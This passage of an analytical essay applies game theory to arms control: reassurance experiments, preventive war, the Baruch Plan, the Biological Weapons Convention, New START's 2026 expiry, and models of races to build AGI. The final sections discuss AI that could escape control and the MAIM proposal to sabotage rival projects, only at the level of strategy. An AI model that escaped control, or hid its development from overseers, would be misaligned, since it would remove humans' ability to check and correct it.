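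An earlier round can solve the problem if its stakes are right. Let its payoffs be *x* times those in the table. A hostile player who cooperates in that round to look benign gives up *x*/3 dollars, whatever the partner does. In return, the player gets a one-in-three chance of fooling a benign partner in the second round, which would bring an extra 67 cents. That chance is worth 22 cents on average, so pretending loses money on average once *x* is above two thirds.

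A benign player who cooperates in the first round loses *x*/3 if the partner turns out to be hostile. If the partner is benign, the player gains *x*/3 at once and 67 cents later. The risk is worth taking as long as *x* is below 2. When *x* is between two thirds and 2, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so they can safely trust each other in the second.

Kydd proved that such a range exists however little the players trust each other at the start, but it narrows as that trust falls. If only one player in ten is benign, the first-round stakes have to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the later ones. Governments would have trouble setting stakes within so narrow a range, since they cannot put exact values on a missile or a treaty.

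### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. They varied the first-round stakes from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes, and set the chance that a player was benign at one in three, one in two or two in three.

As Kydd had predicted, concessions helped show which players were benign. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the first round came from benign players, while at the highest stakes nearly 85 per cent did. Players also trusted a concession more when it had put more money at risk. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

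Yet benign pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, just over 40 per cent of them cooperated at best. When two players in three were benign, the highest rate was 54 per cent. When only one in three was benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

Many players lost money by being too suspicious. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect 91 cents from cooperating in the first round and 65 cents from defecting. Benign players defected 43 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating was the better choice for them. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

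The students were strangers who interacted for only two moves, while governments can reassure each other for years. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, and could be sure that a cooperative move was genuine. A government has to judge whether the missiles its rival has just scrapped were already obsolete. I expect that uncertainty to make reassurance harder between states, though experienced diplomats may handle it better than students.

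### Promises that will stop being worth keeping

A state that intends to keep an agreement may still be unable to guarantee that it will keep it in the future. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in 1995, and used it to explain how two states that know everything about each other can still fight a war both would rather avoid. If one is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand more, and no promise it makes now will bind it then. The declining state may therefore attack while it can still win. This is called preventive war. It differs from war caused by the reciprocal fear of surprise attack because the declining state does not expect to be attacked soon, or perhaps ever.

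In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the idea on 470 students in Nanjing. A rising player twice offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and each time the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, cancels all offers, and gives the winner the full 20. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning the first time but only 30 per cent the second.

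Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has almost no reason to offer anything in the second, when fighting would bring the declining player an average of 1. The declining player should therefore fight, which leaves the rising player with an average of −1. A division of 12 and 8 would be better for both, but the rising player would have to hand over 2 tokens in the second stage, when nothing compels it to.

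| Version | Value of fighting at once | War predicted? | Declining players who fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | Yes | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | No | 41% |
| Rising player's later offer is binding | 11 | No | 44% |
| Players can chat beforehand | 11 | Yes | 29% |
| Same pair plays 20 times | 11 | Yes | 37% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 | 7 | No | 27% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 | 15 | Yes | 72% |

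Binding promises reduced war less than the theory predicts, partly because rising players promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases, their two offers totalled less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from fighting. Chat worked better, although nobody could enforce what the players said. Some pairs seem to have agreed on 5 tokens in each stage. A first offer of 5 led to a fight 31 per cent of the time with chat and 66 per cent without it.

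War was rarer when fighting was expensive, as the popular argument about shared danger would predict. When declining players faced the high cost and received all 10 tokens in the first stage, they fought only 8 per cent of the time, and war almost disappeared in the later rounds. In theory, the commitment problem vanishes once fighting costs 6 tokens or more, because the 10 tokens already received are then worth at least as much as a war. The rising player still cannot make a believable promise, but the declining player no longer needs one. Declining players ended up with less under this peace. Their average fell from 10.2 tokens in the basic game to 9.0 when fighting was expensive, while the rising players' average rose from 3.7 to 5.8.

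The same result is less encouraging for arms treaties. If war is too terrible to fight over a shift in power, it is also too terrible to fight over a broken treaty, so the large common loss that deters attack also deters the harshest punishment for cheating.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced all these problems in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The plan that Acheson and Lilienthal approved that spring would have given an international authority control of uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would have been barred from running such plants themselves, so an inspector who found a country running one would not have had to work out what it was for. If a government seized the authority's plants on its territory, other governments would have had a warning and plants on their own territory.

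President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added sure punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a different proposal five days later.

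| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **What comes first** | International control and inspection | A ban on atomic weapons, with existing bombs destroyed within three months |
| **What comes later** | The United States gives up its bombs | Talks on how to check the ban |
| **Who punishes violators** | The UN, with no veto | National governments punish their own citizens; the veto stays |

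Both sides described the same danger and wanted the other to take the first risk. The American proposal would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet project had stopped. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists had yet to make one.

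The veto mattered to Moscow because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN. It may have mattered less in practice than either side claimed, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States for a serious violation would have meant a war between great powers, whatever the voting rules. Baruch's rule could not have made anyone willing to fight such a war, even if it made the war lawful.

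The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the plan needed Soviet consent. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

### Did either side mean to accept?

Some of the Americans who drafted the original plan were probably willing to give up the bomb. Truman was more cautious, and wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The same month, the United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. Washington would perhaps have carried out Baruch's plan if Moscow had accepted it in full, but American officials showed little interest in changing the order of its steps.

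Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, and his spies were supplying American designs. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. In 1947 Soviet diplomats offered periodic inspection of declared plants, which would not have revealed undeclared ones. Stalin would probably not have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb while the Americans knew how to make one.

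The last of the five conditions for shared danger to produce cooperation clearly failed, because neither government expected the other to restrain itself. The fourth also failed for the Soviet Union, because Stalin's most pressing fear was an American bomb, and giving up his own project would have left him more exposed to it. Only the United States had the weapon in 1946, so the danger that both sides would later share was still mostly a forecast. A better inspection system might have eased the American fear of cheating, but it would not have given Stalin a reason to remain without a bomb.

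### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Its members can keep small quantities for peaceful or protective work, such as making vaccines. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

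The United States could accept this because it had already given up biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little more of it. President Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and that cheap germ weapons would mainly help poorer countries. Giving them up was therefore worthwhile for the United States whether or not the Soviet Union complied, much as cutting CFCs was.

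The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines as cover for work on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

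Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that his superiors assured him the Americans were cheating too. He believed it until he toured American sites in 1991. Without inspectors, an official who wanted to think the worst had no way to find out otherwise. The weapons Alibek described included smallpox, which is contagious and could have spread back to Soviet cities, but this shared danger did not stop the people who made them.

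### The verification protocol

In the 1990s the convention's members tried to add inspections. By 2001 they had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. That July the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed.

American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research. Both objections had some force. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. In the terms used for missiles, *p* would be low and the risk to honest states considerable. But in September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory and copied a Soviet germ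 bomb, both to study the threat. Foreigners who learned of such projects could reasonably wonder whether they were only defensive, and regular visits might have reassured them.

Members set up a working group in 2022 to look again at compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to check compliance with the help of AI. The convention still has no inspectors, and the working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, though its mandate lets it continue until the next review conference, due by 2027.

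### Why the superpowers could agree on missiles

Missiles were easier to check because, from the 1960s, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos and submarine yards from space, without inspectors or permission. Rubio (2026) writes in *RUBIO: The next era of nuclear arms control* that the Cold War agreements relied on "intricate, constant systems to verify compliance" between adversaries who had little reason to believe each other.

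In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that satellites could check. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles. A nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build, so a violator could not gain much before the other side noticed. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it broke the treaty.

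The ABM Treaty also suited each side's own interests. If one built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and both would have spent a fortune without gaining an advantage. SALT required little sacrifice for a different reason. It counted launchers but not the warheads on them, which satellites could not see, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile.

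The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further by abolishing all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. A total ban is easier to check than a limit on numbers, because finding a single missile proves a violation. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's bases, which Moscow had resisted for forty years. Inspection technology had improved, but Gorbachev's willingness to open Soviet bases was the larger change.

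New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data.

### Why the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted a defence against small arsenals such as North Korea's. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation. DiNanno said in his speech that Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage", and that the United States was now close to deploying missiles with the ranges the treaty had banned.

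He had a similar complaint about short-range nuclear weapons. In 1991 and 1992 American and Russian leaders each promised to withdraw or destroy many of them, without a treaty or inspections. By his account, the United States kept its promise while Russia modernised and expanded its stockpile, which now numbers in the thousands. New START did not cover these weapons, so it applied to almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's.

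New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) blames the suspension on American hostility and missile defences, and says that Russia nevertheless promised to stay within the numerical limits and that the United States then did the same. The limits outlasted the inspections by nearly six years. Each side could still count the other's launchers by satellite, and so check part of what the other was doing without visits.

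### After 5 February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but according to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the United States never formally replied.

DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February that the treaty could not legally be extended again. This was true, but Putin had offered voluntary restraint, which did not need an extension. DiNanno's stronger argument was that limits shared only with Russia no longer made sense while China was expanding its arsenal without any. He announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", although the limits had been the same for both countries.

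The Russian Foreign Ministry declared that neither side was bound by New START any longer, but a week later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) also reports that negotiators had discussed a six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. On 12 February, the ministry's spokeswoman said that Russia's position had not changed (TASS, 2026).

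A tacit arrangement remained, in which each side could answer the other's build-up with its own. It is fragile because both sides can add warheads quickly. DiNanno mentioned stored American warheads that the president could order into service. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if a race began. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva said that Washington was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve (quoted in Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*).

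Talks did not follow. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

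On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Although they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

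China has an obvious reason to avoid limits on its arsenal, which AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing has long insisted that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said on the day of the summit that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". The dispute of 1946 was also over who should take the first step, and the United States had the larger arsenal then too. Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand, which may leave some room for talks.

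Old suspicions about testing have also returned. DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling the explosion to hide it from seismic instruments. Chinese and American officials have since discussed the accusation privately. If the accusation is true, instruments that can monitor large underground tests still miss some small ones.

### Should mutual vulnerability have ended the arms race?

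Once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, extra weapons seemed to add nothing. Bernard Brodie had written in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars, not win them. Jervis developed this into a theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that if neither side can protect its cities, superiority is useless, the security dilemma no longer drives them to arm, and each can ignore the other's new missiles. The theory fits the absence of war between the superpowers but not their weapons building, which Jervis regarded as a failure to understand the world they lived in.

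Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that governments understood mutual vulnerability well enough. Secure nuclear forces are hard to build and may not stay secure, because better sensors and more accurate missiles can find and destroy forces that were once safe. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War. States therefore have reason to add weapons when they fear losing their ability to retaliate, and to try to escape mutual vulnerability when they might succeed.

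In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that American leaders in the 1970s doubted that mutual vulnerability was stable, and used arms control partly to steer the competition away from numbers, where the Soviet Union was doing well, and towards technology, where the United States was ahead. If he is right, some of the limited agreements were as much a way to compete in the arms race as a way to escape it. The lack of warhead limits in SALT is consistent with this, although the difficulty of counting warheads from space would also explain it.

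Jervis himself recorded another objection, from those who wanted weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles. They pointed out that the United States had to protect Western Europe as well as avoid war, and that its threat to retaliate for an attack there was harder to believe. DiNanno used the same reasoning in 2026 when he named commitments to allies as a reason not to keep New START's limits.

The critics explain arms racing better than Jervis does, but they do not refute his account of why the superpowers avoided war. A state may doubt that enough of its missiles would survive an attack, while its rival doubts that it could destroy them all. Both doubts encourage building, and the rival's doubt also discourages it from attacking. A modest chance of terrible retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but to agree to stop building, each side must be confident that its forces will still be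 safe years later.

China's nuclear buildup is now a test of the two views. For decades China kept a small arsenal, as Jervis would have advised. The United States expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and American officials treat that growth as a reason to expand their own forces. A few hundred warheads could ruin any country they reached, but Chinese planners must consider how many would survive a first strike and get past American defences.

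## Races in which the winner gains and everyone bears the disaster

In the nuclear arms race, one superpower could pull ahead for a few years, but the other would catch up. Some technologies might instead give whoever completes them first a lasting advantage, and might also cause a disaster that would hurt the losers as badly as the winner. Most recent models of such races are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work of economic or military importance.

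Three of these models differ on whether a worse disaster would make the rivals more careful. In all three, the rivals are rational and understand the danger.

### A lead that is worth less than the danger

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between developing carefully and accelerating by spending less on safety. One country will reach AGI first and get *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

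| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*. That improvement is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it brings the loss *c*. Restraint by both is therefore an equilibrium when

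*c* > (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and two careful countries have equal chances of winning. If one accelerates, its chance rises to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. Let *c* be each country's expected loss from disaster if either or both accelerate. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. They would get 60 each by being careful, but a country that accelerates alone gets 66, so both accelerate and get 50. If *c* is 30, accelerating alone brings 46, less than the 60 from both being careful, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A country loses by accelerating alone once *c* exceeds 16, well below the 80 that separates winning from losing, because accelerating only improves its odds.

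Both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because a country whose rival accelerates still gains 16 by accelerating too. The same is true of mutual acceleration in Conitzer's game where one actor is enough to cause the disaster.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that if these beliefs are right, a race would be extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or to a loss of control over the AI. They conclude that cooperation is achievable, but it is not guaranteed, because a stag hunt can also end with everyone hunting hares.

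Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *C* be what each earns per round if both are careful, and *F* what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country chooses its pace once and keeps to it, restraint by both is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

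With *c* at 10, the term in square brackets is 6. Careful development then has to earn over 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and over 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, as Abraham and colleagues conclude, but only when *c* is small. With *c* at 30, the term is −14, and restraint survives even if accelerating alone earns 1.5 more per round at a 10 per cent chance, or 13 more at 50 per cent. A higher chance of AGI arriving gives more weight to its final payoffs, whether they favour racing or restraint.

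Two countries that can respond to each other's actions could also agree to be careful until one of them accelerates, after which both would accelerate permanently. This threat works if AGI is far enough off and both countries do better when both are careful than when both accelerate. Each country also has to notice when the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

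### A loss that drops out of the choice

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much gloomier conclusion. In his model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The leader, who deploys first, gets most of the value if the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

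Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it, and will prefer to lead once *V* is above

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A developer with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would wait until *V* was above

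(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The table shows the range when the winner takes everything, deployment costs 1 and the AGI is 90 per cent likely to be safe.

| Loss in a disaster (*D*) | Leading beats following when *V* is above | Deploying beats doing nothing when *V* is above |
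|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 |

In every row, players deploy once *V* passes 1.1, so a worse disaster does not make anyone deploy sooner. The region grows with the size of the disaster because more of these deployments happen at an expected loss.

The cancellation also applies only to how much damage a disaster would do. A more likely disaster discourages deployment in Tan's model, because the winner gets no prize if the AGI fails. If the chance of a safe AGI falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the value at which players deploy rises from 1.1 to 10.

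Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the damage from a nuclear war counts fully against attacking. In the AGI race, a player that waits is still exposed to the disaster, because its rival deploys instead.

The result depends mostly on this assumption about the rival. Suppose *V* is 5 and *D* is 100. Leading is worth −6.5 and following is worth −10, so each player would rather lead. If nobody deployed, both would get 0. Tan leaves that outcome out of the comparison because he is describing a race that is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it starts. He also leaves the value of waiting for better safety to later research. His model doesn't show that rational players must give up on cooperating, only what they do once they have.

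The common loss matters again if a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading is then worth an extra *D* multiplied by the difference in the probability of safety. If *D* is 100, a player that rates its own AGI as 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's as 80 per cent gains an extra 10 from leading. It would deploy even if a safe AGI had no value, just to keep the rival from going first. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If every developer thinks its own AGI would be the safest, fear of disaster makes them all hurry.

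Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI put up money that the other player does not have to risk. In his model, this fully corrects the incentive only if the sum is twice *D*, which he admits no company or state could pay if the disaster were global ruin. The second is to guarantee the loser part of the prize. With the numbers above and *D* at 100, that share would have to be about 48 per cent. Few governments would promise a rival nearly half the gains from a technology they hoped to control, and a winner as dominant as Tan describes could easily break the promise.

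Tan also predicts that a limited accident would not slow the race, because the prize would still be there. But an accident could change what each player expects the other to do next, and in his model that expectation is fixed.

### Rivals that watch each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than a firm's top development speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once that firm goes further, disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

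A firm "races" by developing at full speed and "paces" by advancing only as fast as safety research. Its own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress keeps lowering its profits just as fast. These two amounts divide the possible risk levels into three ranges.

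The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ and a discount rate of 3). With the simplifying assumption that the danger is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research, the limits are 0.5 and 1.0. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current rate of profit.

| Rate at which disaster strikes | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Equilibrium |
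|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

At the lowest risk, both firms make more money by racing, even allowing for the chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, not because it would kill people. The public might therefore want the firms to pace at a much lower level of risk than the firms themselves would.

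In the middle range, each firm wants to pace if the other will. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows. The leader gets 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but it is enough to keep a rational firm racing.

When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not, because the leader's speed determines the danger as long as it is ahead. A firm that is behind cannot make anyone safer by slowing down. Tan's players can never reduce the danger this way, because in his model someone deploys at once whatever each of them does.

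Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not reach it from where they start. If their systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the existing systems would stay dangerous during a pause, and the leader may prefer to keep racing rather than wait for safety research to catch up.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at some levels of danger where it was previously the only one.

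### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, during which a firm's new models are invisible to its rival and bring neither profit nor danger. This lets a firm race in secret for the whole delay. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead that the rival can never close.

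In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table and a disaster rate of 0.9, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.61 time units, in which a racing firm could more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. When the disaster rate is lower, the limit is shorter and the firms need more openness. At a rate of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09 units, enough for profits to grow by about a fifth.

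When the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. But with any delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this version, so this result does not strictly contradict their earlier one that high risk rules out racing. Still, it suggests that fear of disaster protects less reliably when firms can't see each other's work.

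One proposal is for firms to have their unreleased models tracked by an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A firm would benefit from this because its rivals would have less reason to race if they could see that it was pacing itself.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, because companies use new models in their own research before selling them. If such a model could cause the disaster, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger sooner, which should discourage it a little. Its rival and the public would face the same danger without knowing it.

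### One example for all three models

The three models can be reconciled by asking what each player expects its rival to do. Suppose a side can deploy now and win a prize of *V* = 10, unless there is a disaster. The chance of disaster is *p* = 0.1 if either side deploys, and in a disaster each side loses *L* = 1,000. The expected value of deploying is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91.

Holding back is worth 0 if the rival also holds back. If the rival deploys instead, this side has no chance of the prize and an expected loss of 100. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if this side does not. Holding back is then worth −100*q*, and deploying is better when *q* is above

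1 − (1 − *p*)*V* / (*pL*),

which is 91 per cent. If the disaster would cost 10,000, the figure is 99.1 per cent.

| Chance that the rival will deploy anyway | *L* = 1,000: deploy | *L* = 1,000: hold back | *L* = 10,000: deploy | *L* = 10,000: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −91 | **0** | −991 | **0** |
| 50% | −91 | **−50** | −991 | **−500** |
| 95% | **−91** | −95 | −991 | **−950** |
| 100% | **−91** | −100 | **−991** | −1,000 |

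(The better choice for each size of disaster is in bold.)

Abraham and colleagues ask what a country should do if it expects its rival to be careful, as in the top row, and so they find that restraint can last. Tan's result belongs to the bottom row, where the rival is certain to deploy. Deploying first is then better by 9, whether the loss from a disaster is 1,000, 10,000 or a million. In the rows between, a worse disaster makes restraint more attractive. If the rival is 95 per cent likely to deploy, a side deploys when it would lose 1,000 in a disaster and holds back when it would lose 10,000.

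In Fudenberg and Koh's model, *q*, the chance that the rival deploys, depends partly on what this side does, because the rival is watching. Suppose a side could reduce *q* from 95 to 60 per cent by visibly holding back. Holding back would then be worth −60 instead of −95, and would be the better choice even if the disaster were the smaller one.

A government would need a very low opinion of its rival to be 91 per cent sure that the rival would accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin. With several rivals, a government can be much less pessimistic about each one and still do better by deploying. If each of seven rivals has an independent 50 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is just over 99.2 per cent. That makes deploying the better choice even when the disaster would mean a loss of 10,000. Tan expects his result to hold for any number of players, and having more players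 makes his assumption about the rival easier to believe.

Warnings about the disaster can therefore change the decision of a government that is 95 per cent sure its rival will deploy, but not that of a government that is completely sure. The second government would need evidence that the rival might stop, or some way of stopping it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop such a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the AI company Scale AI. They argued that if a rival were building an AI that could dominate a state or escape control, that state would threaten to sabotage the project, first covertly and, if necessary, by open attack. If every leading state's projects faced this threat, none could expect to win by suddenly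 racing ahead. They called this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction.

The threat would work differently from the common loss. In the example with a rival that is certain to deploy, suppose that each side can stop the other's project in time with probability *s*. A side whose project is stopped loses the 5 it has spent. A side that waits and tries to stop its rival can expect to lose 100(1 − *s*), while a side that makes a dash can expect to lose 5*s* + 91(1 − *s*). Waiting is better when *s* is above about 64 per cent, whether the loss from the disaster is 1,000 or 10,000. A dash becomes unattractive because the side that makes it would probably lose its investment and miss the prize.

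The common loss matters more to the side making the threat, because it gives that side a reason to carry the threat out. This is the proposal's main advantage over nuclear retaliation, which comes too late to save the victim. If sabotage is 80 per cent likely to succeed, it reduces the saboteur's expected loss from 100 to 20, a gain of 80. If it also carries a 1 per cent chance of starting a war in which the saboteur would lose 1,000, it adds an expected loss of only 10, so the saboteur still has reason to act. But if the chance of war is 10 per cent, the added expected loss is 100, which is more than the gain, and a rival that can make the same calculation will not believe the threat.

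States would find it very hard to know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and nobody can say exactly when a project becomes intolerable to its rivals. A state that waits too long may find that the dash has succeeded, while one that acts too early has attacked an ordinary research programme. Supporters can reply that large AI projects need huge buildings, a lot of electricity and many employees, so rivals will probably have some idea of what is happening. Uncertainty about the exact limit might also make states more cautious, as it can in brinkmanship, but that argument relies on the same loss of control that made the Cuban missile crisis so dangerous.

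The threat of sabotage may also not last. A leading state could protect its projects, spread them over many sites or use its own AI to defend them. A rival that expected to lose its ability to sabotage them would have a reason to strike early, as in a preventive war. States might agree to leave their projects exposed, much as the ABM Treaty left cities exposed to missiles. However, the superpowers signed that treaty when neither could build a working defence, whereas a state with a promising AI project would be giving up protection it could have.

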